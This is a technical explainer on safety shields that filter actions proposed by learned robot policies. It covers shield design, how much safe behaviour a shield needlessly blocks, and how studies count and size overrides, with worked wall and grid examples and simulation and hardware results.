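# Measuring how often shields override robot policies on hardware, and how often they do so needlessly

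## What does a shield do on a robot, and when does it block too much?

A shield, which control theorists call a safety filter, is software that checks each action a robot's controller proposes before the robot carries it out. If the action looks safe, it goes through unchanged. Otherwise the shield blocks, replaces or corrects it. Engineers use shields because many robots now run learned policies, which are neural networks trained by trial and error or on human demonstrations, and nobody can tell by inspecting such a network that it will never drive a robot into a person. A shield is simpler and uses an explicit model of how the robot moves, so its designers can prove properties of its behavior.

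A shield supervises a robot's controller, called the nominal policy. When the shield changes the policy's action at a control step, that is called an override, or intervention. A shield blocks too much when it overrides actions that would have been safe. The robot then moves slowly, takes detours or stops before finishing a job it could have completed. Researchers call such a shield conservative, and use "permissive" for one that lets most safe actions through.

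An override can be warranted, though. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026) tested a shield on vision-language-action policies, large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. In simulated tasks with moving hazards, the overrides helped on balance. The shield cut the share of episodes with a collision from 65.62% to 27.27% and raised the share of safe successes, in which the robot finishes the task without a safety violation, from 29.35% to 50.43%. Task success counted regardless of collisions barely changed, going from 62.93% to 61.38%.

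### The control loop

At each control step, the policy turns a sensor reading into a proposed action, such as a wheel speed or a set of joint positions. The shield checks the proposal, and the robot executes whatever action the shield passes on. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) divides the shield into a monitor that tests the proposal, a fallback policy that can keep the robot safe from then on, and an intervention scheme that produces the executed action when the proposal fails.

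A shield can run at a different rate from the controller. On the wheeled robot in the hardware study *ORN-CBF* (2025), the controller ran at 20 steps per second and the shields at 200. The share of steps with an override therefore means little unless we know whether the study counted controller steps or shield steps.

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) uses the term pre-shielding for shields that give the policy a list of safe actions to choose from. Post-shielding checks the action after the policy has chosen it, which produces overrides that can be counted. A pre-shielded policy cannot propose a forbidden action, so its log can show no overrides even if the list leaves out many safe actions.

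### Two ways to override

A wheeled robot is driving at 1 m/s straight at a wall. It can brake at 1 m/s², so it needs 0.5 m to stop (the speed squared, divided by twice the deceleration). The policy proposes a speed ten times a second, always 1 m/s, and each step at that speed moves the robot 0.1 m. The shield can accept the proposal if the wall is at least 0.6 m away. If the wall is closer, the robot couldn't stop before hitting it after taking the step.

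One kind of shield replaces the policy's proposed action with a different one. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) call this action replacement in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*. The substitute is usually a fallback such as full braking, though some designs pick a random safe action. This kind of shield doesn't intervene until the last moment, which Wang and colleagues point out can cause chatter. If the policy keeps steering back towards the edge of the safe region, control switches back and forth between the policy and the fallback, and the robot moves in jerks.

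Action projection instead replaces the proposed action with the closest safe one. A typical rule for the wall caps the robot's approach speed at a fixed multiple of the remaining distance. With a multiple of one per second, a robot 0.4 m from the wall may approach at up to 0.4 m/s. The shield therefore reduces the proposed 1 m/s to 0.4 m/s. The correction size is the distance between the proposed and executed actions, here 0.6 m/s.

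The projecting shield starts making tiny corrections as soon as the robot is less than 1 m from the wall. The replacing shield does nothing until 0.6 m, then brakes with full force. Projection therefore overrides the policy more often, but its overrides start smaller, so which shield seems more intrusive depends on whether one measures count or initial size. With projection, the robot also never quite touches the wall, which is a problem if its task is to dock with a charger mounted there.

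### Building a shield from rules and a model

Much of the research on shields for learned policies comes from formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves programs correct. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) start from a rule in temporal logic, a notation for stating what must always hold, what must eventually happen and in what order. The rule can be simple, such as "the robot never hits the wall", or involve timing, such as "once the valve opens, it stays open for at least three seconds". Software translates the rule into a small state machine that detects any violation.

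The second ingredient is an abstract model of the robot and its surroundings, with a finite number of states. For the wall, each state could consist of the distance in floor cells and the speed in cells per step. The model can omit colours, goals and anything else that doesn't affect safety.

The rule and the model together define a game. The robot picks an action, the environment responds in the worst way the model allows, and the robot loses if it ever enters an unsafe state. An algorithm solves the game backwards by marking the unsafe states, then every state from which the environment can force the robot into a marked one, and repeating until no new marks appear. Suppose the robot is moving three cells per step and can reduce its speed by one each step. Even if it brakes immediately, it will cover two more cells, then one, before it stops. The algorithm therefore marks every state in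 which the robot has that speed and the wall is at most three cells away, even though at three cells the crash is still two steps away. The shield allows every action that keeps the robot in unmarked states and blocks the rest.

Such a shield forbids nothing that its model shows to be safe, so if it blocks too much, the cause is the model. A worst-case model treats a rare gust the same as an everyday breeze, which Könighofer and colleagues concede can be overly conservative. Their remedy is a probabilistic shield, which allows an action if the risk of a later violation stays below a threshold. In their grid-world simulation of a delivery drone in wind, a shield that tolerated no risk sent the drone the long way round a building and lowered its final reward. Thresholds of 3% and 5% let it fly between the buildings, slightly further from the walls than it flew with no shield. *Easy-to-Use Shielding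 for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also varies the threshold in a simulated grid world, where choosing 0.01 or 0.001 determines how far an agent must keep from lava.

### Barrier, reachability and predictive filters

Control engineers do the same job with tools that work directly on continuous speeds and positions. Reachability analysis computes, for every state, the smallest clearance the robot would have if it steered as well as physics allows. If that clearance is negative, no controller can prevent a collision. The remaining states form the largest possible safe region, but the computation required by the standard grid method grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

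A control barrier function is a formula that is positive inside a safe region and zero on its edge. The shield limits how fast the value can fall, and the limit tightens as the value nears zero. The speed rule for the wall worked this way, with distance as the barrier function. Barrier filters take little compute and usually override by projection. But designers have to find a valid formula themselves, and Wang and colleagues note that valid formulas often enclose a smaller region than the largest safe one.

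*Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) describes a predictive safety filter as one that tests, at each step as the robot moves, whether an optimisation over its coming moves still has a feasible solution. Model predictive shielding, a simpler related method, simulates one step of the nominal policy followed by a backup manoeuvre, and accepts the step if the whole path stays safe and ends somewhere the robot can remain.

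Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, find that this design can cause needless overrides because the shield tests only the backup manoeuvre, not the policy's own plan. For example, the robot might be 0.4 m from the wall, still moving at 1 m/s but halfway through a turn that will take it clear. If the only backup is to brake in a straight line, which takes 0.5 m, the shield blocks the turn. Kim and colleagues show that a method called gatekeeper reduces the problem by searching over later moments at which to switch to the backup.

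### Four outcomes, two error rates

Judging whether a shield blocked too much requires comparing its decisions with whether each action was truly safe. An action is truly safe if the robot can still stay out of danger after taking it. Driving at a wall from ten metres away is safe in this sense, even under a policy that would never brake, because the shield can still step in later. Each proposed action is therefore either safe or unsafe, and either allowed or blocked, which gives four cells.

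| | Shield accepts | Shield refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Proposal is safe** | correct pass | needless override |
| **Proposal is unsafe** | miss | needed override |

The over-blocking rate is the share of safe proposals that the shield refuses, or needless overrides divided by the top row's total. The miss rate is the share of unsafe proposals that the shield accepts, or misses divided by the bottom row's total.

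Suppose a policy proposes 1,000 actions, 950 safe and 50 unsafe, and the shield blocks 95 of the safe ones and 48 of the unsafe ones. The over-blocking rate is 10% and the miss rate is 4%. The intervention rate, overrides as a share of all steps, is 14.3%. About two in three overrides (95 of 143) are needless, because the policy proposes far more safe actions than unsafe ones.

Designers give more weight to missing an unsafe action, which can wreck the robot or hurt someone, than to a needless override, which wastes time or makes the task fail. Krasowski and colleagues build this asymmetry into their definitions. Their provably safe shield accepts only actions it can verify as safe, so it may refuse safe actions that it cannot verify.

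At its extreme, this preference makes the robot useless. A shield that refuses every proposal and keeps the robot parked next to the wall has a miss rate of zero and no collisions, so it would rank first in a table that reports only collisions. But its over-blocking rate is 100%, and every episode is a stall, meaning that it ends without success or a safety violation because the robot stopped making progress.

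Less extreme versions turn up in experiments. *Winning a Won Game* (2026) tested several shields on a four-legged robot jumping a 25 cm gap, with 1,000 simulated episodes for each shield. The shield designed only to avoid danger rarely let the robot complete the jump, because its definition of safety didn't require getting across. A robot can also come to a halt when its planner keeps proposing steps that the shield blocks. *Plug in the Safety Chip* (Yang, Raman and colleagues, 2023) shielded a language model that plans household tasks, and reported that masking an unsafe step gives the planner no new information, so it will probably propose something similar again.

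Error rates also depend on which states are measured. Wang and colleagues compared how often several shields misclassified states on a simulated race car. A learned barrier function had the highest false unsafe rate, 36.83%, but never labelled an unsafe state safe. The car still passed more gates on average with this shield (90.46) than with the exact safe region (80.05). Wang and colleagues suggest that the network made most of its errors outside the states that mattered for the race. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026) notes that override rates also depend on where the policy takes the robot and how often it proposes something unsafe there. An over-blocking rate measured over all states therefore doesn't describe a robot in use, which requires a rate measured over the policy's actual proposals.

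### Why hardware adds caution

A shield guarantees safety only for the robot its model describes, and no model matches a physical robot exactly. In *Safety-Critical Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots via Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (2026), the humanoid weighed 102 kg, but its control model assumed 96 kg. Commands also arrive late, and sensors are noisy. Krasowski and colleagues therefore require the model's predictions to include everything the real system might do. In practice, this means the shield is designed for a robot that performs somewhat worse than the real one.

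A single number can set how much extra caution a barrier filter applies. The robust filter in *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (2026) subtracts a margin from the barrier value that the model predicts for the next step, and accepts the action only if the reduced value still passes the test.

In the wall example, suppose the shield allows for brakes that manage only 0.8 m/s², a command that takes effect 0.2 s late, and a range sensor that reads 5 cm too far. Braking could then take up to 0.625 m, and the robot could travel another 0.2 m during the delay. With 0.05 m added for the sensor error and 0.1 m for the next control step, the shield has to start refusing at 0.975 m from the wall instead of 0.6 m. On a run where the brakes work fully, the command takes effect on time and the sensor reads correctly, every refusal in those extra 37.5 cm is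 needless.

*Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* (2023) isolated the effect of observation delay in a simulated grid world, where a robot collected treasure while a child chased it. With one of the two temporal-logic shields tested, raising the delay from zero to three steps increased the average number of interventions per 2,000 steps from 90.9 to 122.0 (about 4.5% to 6.1% of steps). The robot's score fell by more than a third, from 42.5 to 26.8. The shield had to keep the robot further from the child's last known position, which reduced the score far more than the modest rise in interventions would suggest.

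Safety margins can prevent collisions. In the hardware runs of *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026), a wheeled robot with a learned barrier filter sometimes moved just outside its predicted safe region, possibly because of model mismatch or measurement noise. It still hit nothing in ten obstacle layouts because the designers had added a buffer around the obstacles.

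### Where the hardware evidence comes from

Much temporal-logic shielding has been tested only in simulation. A typical example is *Shielded Reinforcement Learning Under Dynamic Temporal Logic Constraints* (Yüksel, Buyukkocak and Aksaray, March 2026), which enforces rules such as "visit one of two moving chargers in every window of 90 time steps" by adding a correction to the policy's action. The paper tests the method in two simulated case studies, modeling the robot as a point that can move in any direction at limited speed. The robot satisfied the rules in 99.56% and 95.2% of cases and earned less reward than an unconstrained one. The shield leaves a margin for disturbances by planning as if the robot's top speed were lower by the largest possible disturbance, but there has been no test with real motors and sensors to check whether that margin is the right size.

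Measurements on physical robots come largely from control-theoretic filters, which engineers have run on drones, quadrupeds, hopping robots and fixed-wing aircraft, according to Wang and colleagues. An exception is the temporal-logic module that Yang and colleagues tried both in simulation and on a real robot. This shield checks whole task steps such as "walk to the bathroom", so the number of times it overrides the robot cannot be compared with a count of corrected wheel speeds.

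## How permissive is a shield before the robot runs?

Much of a shield's permissiveness depends on its safety rule and its model, so designers can work that part out before the robot moves. If they built the shield by solving a game, they can list every action it refuses and check each refusal against a more detailed model.

### Solving the game on a small grid

In a simple example, a robot moves along a row of twelve floor cells that ends at a wall. Its state is its distance from the wall (1 to 12 cells) and its speed (0 to 3 cells per step), giving 48 states. At each step the policy picks a new speed, at most one above or below the current one, and the robot moves that many cells towards the wall. It crashes if the distance falls to zero.

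The algorithm first marks the three states in which every choice drives the robot into the wall on the next step. These are speed 2 at one cell from the wall and speed 3 at one or two cells. The second pass marks speed 3 at three cells, because even braking would leave the robot one cell from the wall at speed 2. The third pass marks no new states, so the remaining 44 form the winning region, from which the robot can stay safe forever.

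The shield allows an action exactly when it leads to another state in the winning region. For example, when the robot is five cells from the wall at speed 2, the policy may slow to 1 or stay at 2. Speeding up to 3 would leave the robot two cells from the wall, too close to stop. The whole shield is equivalent to a minimum distance from the wall for each new speed: one cell for standing still, two for speed 1, four for speed 2 and seven for speed 3. Across the 48 states, the policy has 120 choices, and the shield allows 96 of them.

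### Maximal, but only for the model

Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026), in *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety*, call a strategy winning if it always leaves the policy at least one action and permits only safe paths. A winning strategy is maximally permissive if it permits every path that any other winning strategy permits. The grid shield is maximally permissive because each of the 24 choices it blocks leads to a crash, at once or within a few steps, so no safe shield could allow any of them.

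Alshiekh and colleagues prove the same property for their temporal-logic shields. For any action the shield blocks, they construct an environment that fits both the model and everything observed so far, and in which the action could lead to a violation whatever the policy did next. The robot's actual environment may be different, so a block that is necessary under the model may still be needless on the robot.

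Their example is a 100-litre water tank that must not overflow. Once the inlet valve opens, it has to stay open for three seconds, and the model specifies only that between 1 and 2 litres flow in per second. The shield blocks opening the valve above 93 litres, since another 6 litres could flow in. If the pipe in one building never delivers more than 1 litre per second, opening the valve at 96 litres would be safe there. Blocking it between 93 and 96 litres is then needless, even though the shield is maximally permissive for its model.

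How much a shield permits also depends on its safety rule. Cano and colleagues computed shields for a simulated car that limit its speed, acceleration and jerk (how fast the acceleration changes) as well as its position. Each shield was maximally permissive for its rule, but as they added limits, the car tended to avoid high speeds and sharp turns and took longer to finish.

### What a coarser model costs

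Realistic models have so many states that designers have to merge some. If the grid shield merges cells in pairs, for example, it may be unable to tell whether the robot is three or four cells from the wall, so it can allow only actions that are safe from both cells.

Uncertainty about position has a similar effect. For robots that cannot observe their exact state, *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) requires every state that could follow from the robot's current belief (the states it might be in) to stay within the winning region. If the position estimate could place the robot one cell too far from the wall throughout a run, the grid shield has to treat every distance as one cell shorter.

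Solving the game again under each assumption gives these minimum distances, in cells:

| New speed | Exact model | Blocks of two | Blocks of four | One cell of position error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 5 | 9 | 5 |
| 3 | 7 | 9 | never | 8 |
| **Safe choices allowed** | 96 | 86 | 60 | 86 |
| **Share lost** | 0% | 10.4% | 37.5% | 10.4% |

With blocks of four, the shield never allows the robot to choose speed 3 anywhere on the row. The robot needs only three cells to brake from that speed, moving two cells and then one. But in the coarse model each move could cross into a new block, so the shield reserves two whole blocks, or eight cells, for braking.

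Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues (2024) ran into the same problem in *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation*, with a simulated cart that balances a pole. A 30-by-30 grid gave a working shield, but a 20-by-20 grid left no safe cells. They also shielded a simulated satellite that orbits among obstacles. Because square cells fit a circular orbit badly, the shield treated a large area around the central obstacle as unsafe even with 176,400 cells, although the satellite could safely have flown straight on. When they described the satellite's position by angle and radius instead, the shield needed only 27,300 cells and no longer marked this excess area around the central obstacle as unsafe.

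Designers also have to decide whether a shield treats states outside its model as safe or unsafe. *Uppaal Coshy* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that computes shields automatically, and tests it on a simulated ball that a player has to keep bouncing. The model covers a limited range of heights and speeds. Treating everything outside that range as unsafe makes the shield forbid hitting a fast ball, while treating it as safe makes the shield more permissive. The tool also works out where each cell of the model leads by simulating sample points. This can miss rare outcomes, and the shield then allows too much.

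### Which of two shields is more permissive?

In the table, the shield with blocks of two and the shield with position error forbid the same number of safe choices, but different ones. Only the first lets the robot stand still one cell from the wall, and only the second lets it choose speed 3 at eight cells. Neither allows everything the other does, so neither is more permissive in the strict sense. Permissiveness is therefore a partial order, meaning that some pairs of shields can't be ranked.

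A score can rank any two shields, but someone has to choose the weights. *Measuring Permissiveness in Parity Games* (2011) averages a penalty for blocked moves over the course of play, so a lower average means a more permissive strategy. A score also helps when no maximally permissive shield exists. Suppose a robot must eventually return to its charger. A shield could let it wait any finite number of steps first, but not forever, so whatever limit the shield sets, a longer one would be more permissive.

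When a safety rule tolerates some risk, a shield cannot always be both safe and maximally permissive, as Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) prove in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*. In a version of their example, a gust blows a drone left or right with equal probability, and each side has a safe route and a shortcut that ends in a crash. The rule allows at most half of all flights to crash. A policy that takes the shortcut on only one side satisfies the rule, but a policy that takes it on both sides always crashes. The shield's decision depends only on the side the drone is on, not on what the policy would have done on the other. To be safe, the shield has to restrict the shortcut on at least one side, so it interferes with an acceptable policy that takes the shortcut only on that side. Heck and colleagues also show that the usual probabilistic shields, which assess each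 action's risk separately, can let the total risk exceed the limit.

Borquez and Fisac (2026), in *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies*, compare filters by the actions they execute instead of the ones they refuse. They start from a base filter whose monitor measures a safety margin, such as the room a car would have left if it started braking now. Let Δ(η, u) be the margin after action u, given the available information η, and let φₐ(η, u) be the action that filter a executes when the policy proposes u. Filter a is at least as conservative as filter b if

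Δ(η, φₐ(η, u)) ≥ Δ(η, φ_b(η, u))

for every proposal u and every η from which the base filter can guarantee safety. In other words, filter a never leaves less margin than filter b, whatever the policy proposes.

Their example is a car approaching an obstacle, with a filter that blends in some braking once the margin drops below a threshold. A higher threshold, harder braking or more weight on the brakes in the blend makes the filter more conservative. Varying one of these settings produces a family of filters that designers can rank from least to most conservative, and Borquez and Fisac test such a family in simulated car racing. Moving two settings in opposite directions can produce filters that can't be ranked this way. For example, a filter that brakes gently from far away leaves more margin at long range than one that brakes hard at the last moment, but less margin close to the obstacle.

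This ordering can disagree with a comparison of allowed actions. Suppose both grid shields slow the robot by one speed step whenever they refuse a proposal. One cell from the wall, the shield with position error refuses a proposal to stand still, but then makes the robot stand still anyway. The two shields therefore produce different motion only at eight cells from the wall, where the shield with two-cell blocks refuses speed 3. If the margin is the number of cells left after braking to a stop, the shield with two-cell blocks is more conservative by Borquez and Fisac's definition, although neither shield is more permissive in the strict sense.

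### Three filters that rely on a backup manoeuvre

Kim and colleagues compare three filters by their filter-inactive sets, the states in which a filter leaves the policy's action unchanged. Model predictive shielding tests a switch to the backup after one step. Gatekeeper picks the latest workable switching time within a search horizon. A backup control barrier function (backup CBF) projects the policy's actions to keep the robot in a safe region, which consists of all the states from which the backup would succeed.

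Gatekeeper's candidate switching times include the one that model predictive shielding tests, so it lets the policy act in every state where model predictive shielding does, and possibly in more. Kim and colleagues prove a similar result comparing gatekeeper with backup CBF, except at the edge of backup CBF's inactive set. They prove no ranking between backup CBF and model predictive shielding.

They also measured how often each filter kept the nominal policy in two tasks. All the results come from simulation, and each figure is an average over five trials.

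| Simulated task | Backup CBF | Model predictive shielding | Gatekeeper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallway with a moving obstacle | 28.8% | 55.3% | 87.5% |
| Highway driving | 60.8% | 67.5% | 100% |

In the hallway, the obstacle filled the corridor and moved at twice the robot's top speed. The backup manoeuvre was to hide in a side pocket. With backup CBF and model predictive shielding, the robot retreated to the pocket every time the obstacle approached and never reached its goal. With gatekeeper, it hid during the first pass, then left and finished the task. On the highway, the car's lane was clear, but backup CBF and model predictive shielding started an unnecessary lane change because that was their backup manoeuvre.

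Gatekeeper did better because it searched further ahead. In both tasks it certified an average of 6 seconds of the policy's plan, compared with 0.06 and 0.03 seconds for model predictive shielding. Kim and colleagues warn that with a short search horizon, or a coarse grid of switching times, gatekeeper behaves almost like model predictive shielding. A longer horizon or finer grid makes it more permissive but needs more computation. In the hallway, gatekeeper averaged 10.86 ms per decision and model predictive shielding 1.31 ms. Testing the switching times in parallel cut gatekeeper's time there to 1.30 ms.

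The backup policy affects all three filters, since a poor one can rescue the robot from fewer states. But Kim and colleagues describe the effects of horizon, grid and backup policy only in words. They ran each task with one set of horizons and one backup policy, so a designer cannot use their percentages to estimate how much more permissive a filter would be with a longer horizon or a better backup.

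### The same shield under different policies

Offline measures cannot show how often a real policy visits the states where the shield is restrictive. The 37.5% loss for the shield with blocks of four weights every safe choice on the row equally. That shield never refuses a policy that drives at speed 1 to a parking spot five cells from the wall, but if a policy proposes speed 3 whenever the robot could still stop in time, the shield refuses every one of those proposals.

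Heck and colleagues tested one shield, which tolerates no avoidable risk, with three agents in a simulated drone delivery task. The shield allowed 98.7% of the actions chosen by a timid agent trained to prefer safe choices, 76.2% of those chosen by an agent that acted at random, and 16.0% of those chosen by a greedy agent trained only for reward. Many of the shield's refusals for the greedy agent were probably warranted, since that agent crashed with a probability of 91.2% without a shield. In a smaller delivery task, the random agent had the highest share of actions allowed, at 72.2%, compared with 55.4% for the timid agent and 20.7% for the greedy one.

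## How are the frequency and size of overrides measured?

A log of the actions the policy proposed and the actions the robot executed shows how often the shield changed an action and by how much. Studies summarize such logs in different ways, and the choice can make the same run look lightly or heavily shielded.

Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks*, a survey of safety methods for robot arms, define the intervention rate as

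ρ = (1/N) Σᵢ (1/T) Σₜ 𝟙[mₜ = 1]

Here N is the number of episodes, indexed by i, and T is the number of steps in an episode, indexed by t. The flag mₜ is 1 if the system intervened at step t. The indicator 𝟙[mₜ = 1] is 1 when the flag is 1 and 0 otherwise, so the inner sum counts the steps with an intervention. Dividing by T gives the fraction of steps in an episode that had an intervention, and the outer sum averages that fraction over all episodes.

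The flag equals 1 for overrides, but also when the robot stops or asks a person for help, as some robots do when their policy is uncertain. A study that uses the formula for a shield therefore has to specify which events set the flag.

The formula gives every episode the same weight, which matters when episodes differ in length. Suppose a robot finishes nine runs in 20 seconds each without an override, and in a tenth run the shield holds it still for 180 seconds until time runs out. The average of the ten shares is 10%. But the robot spent 180 of its 360 seconds under the shield's control, so the share of all steps is 50%. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) averages over episodes this way for shielded robot arms in simulation.

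Kim and colleagues warn in their survey that intervention rates are highly sensitive to calibration and thresholds, and recommend reporting the rates with the detector's specification and calibration data. For example, the shield that Tabbara and colleagues built uses a neural network to estimate how safe each proposed action is, and overrides any action that scores below a small positive margin, which allows for the network's errors. With a larger margin, the shield overrides more proposals, so the intervention rate can rise even if the robot, task and policy stay the same.

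### Steps, episodes or minutes

Suppose a robot completes ten 20-second runs with a controller that takes 50 steps per second. That makes 1,000 steps per run and 10,000 in total. In each of five runs, the shield overrides 40 consecutive steps, or 0.8 seconds.

The shield has then overridden 2% of steps (200 of 10,000), intervened in 50% of episodes (five of ten), and intervened 1.5 times per minute (five times in 200 seconds). A paper could correctly report any of these figures as its intervention rate.

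Other patterns of overrides change the three figures in different directions:

| Overrides in the ten runs | Share of steps | Share of episodes | Events per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| One block of 40 steps in five runs | 2% | 50% | 1.5 |
| Every second step of that block in five runs | 1% | 50% | 30 |
| 40 isolated steps in five runs | 2% | 50% | 60 |
| One isolated step in every run | 0.1% | 100% | 3 |

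The share of steps measures how much of the time the policy was not in control. The share of episodes is more useful for estimating how many jobs the shield will affect. The event count matters if each override calls a person over or wears out the brakes, but it requires a rule for when one event ends and the next begins. In the second row, the shield lets a step through after each override, which turns one approach to an obstacle into 20 events. Merging overrides less than, say, a fifth of a second apart would return the rate to 1.5 per minute.

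A study can also divide by only the steps in which an override was likely. If the robot spent 1,000 of its 10,000 steps near an obstacle, and all 200 overrides happened in those steps, the shield overrode 20% of the steps near obstacles. This figure depends less on how much empty floor the test course contains, but researchers have to decide what counts as near.

The override rate also depends on whether it is counted per controller step or per shield check. If a shield makes ten checks per controller step, as in *ORN-CBF*, and changes the command in one of every ten, it overrides 10% of checks but affects 100% of controller steps.

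### A humanoid at two standing positions

Liu, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching*, report intervention rates from a physical robot. A Unitree G1 humanoid with a rigid tool on its right wrist stood in front of two adjacent, unpowered wall-mounted switches. A human operator served as the nominal policy, moving the robot's arms through a virtual-reality headset. A barrier filter checked the joint commands about 50 times a second. It kept the tool at least 5 cm from the wall and the unselected switch, but let the tool touch the switch the operator had selected.

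The operator completed six rounds at each of two standing positions. The filter changed the command in 8.45% of eligible cycles at the first position and in 26.78% at the second.

Liu and colleagues do not define "eligible", but their system has several states in which the filter has no command to pass or correct. While teleoperation is paused, there is nothing to check. If the tool reaches the 5 cm limit and the operator keeps pushing, the arm returns to its starting pose in a motion the filter does not control. And if the filter finds no acceptable command, the arm holds its last position. They count these holds separately and report 158, of which 148 lasted no more than two cycles.

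The nearest published total is 22,516 cycles in which the filter had a candidate command to send. It used the operator's command in 71.4% of these, a correction computed from its constraints in 18.6%, and a command only clipped to the joints' speed and position limits in 10.1%. The filter therefore changed the command in 28.6% of cycles across both positions. This combined rate is higher than the rate published for either position, so the three figures can't all count the same thing. The two published rates must either leave out some of the changes, probably the clipping, or divide by a larger number of cycles.

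The share of changed commands also depends on how holds are counted. The longest hold lasted 61.38 seconds, or 3,069 cycles, during which the arm did not respond to the operator. If the operator was asking for movement throughout, each of those cycles was an override. Adding this hold to the candidate cycles would raise the share from about 29% to about 37%.

Liu and colleagues say the two rates describe how often the filter acts, not how hard the task is. The robot's position, the assignment of target switches and the time spent near the boundary all differed between the two sets of rounds. At the second position, the robot stood about 7 cm closer to the wall. Its tool started 12.30 cm from the forbidden switch, compared with 28.49 cm at the first, so the tool had less room to move before the filter became active.

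The test procedure also raised both rates, because after operating the target in each round, the operator deliberately moved the tool towards the wrong switch until the filter stopped it. Overrides before the tool's closest approach to its target better show how much the filter interfered with the job. There were none at the first position, but at the second the filter changed 46, 583 and 4 commands in three of the rounds, and 583 cycles is almost 12 seconds.

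Unlike a trained network, a human operator can also adapt during the test. The headset displayed the filter's state and a running count of corrected steps, so the operator could learn where the filter would step in and avoid triggering it. A network with fixed weights would keep making the same proposals. Its intervention rate with this filter could be higher or lower than the operator's, and the G1 figures are not enough to determine which.

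### How large is a correction?

An override that trims a robot's speed by 1% counts as much in the intervention rate as one that stops it dead. Correction size separates the two. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2023), in *Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters*, define the correction at step k as

cₖ = R^½ (proposed actionₖ − executed actionₖ)

and its size as the length of this vector, ‖cₖ‖. The matrix R weights the components of the action, which is necessary when they have different units. Suppose a shield lowers a robot's forward speed by 0.3 m/s and its turning rate by 0.4 radians per second. With equal weights, the correction size is 0.5. If R gives the turning rate a weight of one quarter, the size falls to 0.36. Correction sizes from two studies are therefore comparable only if both used the same weights and units.

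There are several ways to summarise a whole run. The largest correction shows the worst jolt the shield gave the robot. For the total effort, Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues square all the corrections, add them up and take the square root:

‖C‖ = √(‖c₀‖² + ‖c₁‖² + … )

Squaring gives large corrections extra weight, so one correction of 0.5 contributes as much as 25 corrections of 0.1. The total also grows with run length. A shield that makes the same correction at every step scores twice as high on a run four times as long, so the total is useful only for comparing runs of equal length.

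An average correction also needs a stated denominator. If a shield lowers the speed by 0.6 m/s in 2% of steps, the average is 0.6 m/s over the overridden steps but only 0.012 m/s over all steps. The first average measures how large the overrides are when they occur, and the second measures how much the shield changed the run as a whole.

### When does a small change count as an override?

Counting is easy with a shield that replaces actions, since at each step it has either switched to its fallback or not. A projecting shield can make arbitrarily small changes. Cinun and Hu (2026), in *SAFTER*, give an exact formula for the correction made by their barrier filter for a four-legged robot. The filter's safety condition has the form a·u + b ≥ 0, where u is the input it controls and a and b depend on the robot's state. If the proposal gives the left side a value of Ω, the size of the correction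 is

max(0, −Ω) / ‖a‖

A proposed action that barely fails the condition gets a correction close to zero. Without a minimum size, the intervention rate would include corrections too small to affect the robot's motion.

The same filter shows another reason for a threshold. It works on an auxiliary input, and the executed command lags behind the policy's command even when the safety condition is inactive. If the filter has slowed the robot to 0.5 m/s below the proposed speed when the danger passes, and the gap closes at a rate of 5 per second, the executed speed is still about 0.3 m/s too low a tenth of a second later. A program that only compared the two commands would keep recording overrides after the filter had stopped making them. Logging whether Ω was negative avoids this error.

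Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues count a step as corrected if the correction is at least a set fraction of the executed action, and use 10% in their experiments. The projecting shield in the earlier wall example starts correcting 1 m from the wall. Its corrections are counted from 0.91 m with a 10% tolerance and from 0.67 m with a 50% tolerance. Raising this tolerance changes the statistics but not the robot's motion, whereas changing the safety margin in the shield built by Tabbara and colleagues changes the robot's behavior.

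A relative tolerance can give odd results when the action is a position. In the drone experiment by Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues, the action was a target position measured from the start of a straight line. A correction of 1 cm reaches the 10% tolerance when the executed target is 10 cm from the start, but at 70 cm the correction has to be 7 cm. Measuring from the end of the line instead would change the number of overrides counted without changing the flight. A fixed tolerance in centimetres would avoid this.

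Blending shields have no natural boundary between overriding and not overriding. Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, mix the policy's action with that of a safe controller:

executed action = (1 − λ) × policy's action + λ × safe action

The weight λ rises from 0 in a clearly safe state to 1 at the safety boundary. If m is the remaining safety margin, scaled to run from 1 down to 0, the weight is

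λ = (e^(p(1 − m)) − 1) / (e^p − 1)

The sharpness p determines how late the weight λ rises, and the system learns it during training within a range of 1 to 25. With half the margin left, λ is 38% for p = 1, 7.6% for p = 5 and about 0.0004% for p = 25. Because all three weights are above zero, a count that included every nonzero weight would record an override at nearly every step where the two controllers disagree. A count that included only weights above 10% would record one at this margin only for p = 1.

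Averaging λ over a run avoids choosing a threshold. For a shield that switches completely, λ is always 0 or 1, so its average is the ordinary intervention rate. With blending, an average of 0.2 could mean that the safe controller had a weight of 0.2 throughout or that it took over completely for a fifth of the time. The weight also differs from the correction size, which is λ multiplied by the distance between the safe controller's action and the policy's, so even a weight of 1 changes nothing when the two actions are the same.

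Cao and colleagues tracked λ, the weight given to the safe controller, on a physical cart-pole, a motorised cart that balances a pole, with a controller running 50 times a second. Over three runs, λ fell as the policy learned, so the safe controller had less influence, but a fall in λ cannot be converted into a number of overrides.

### Chattering

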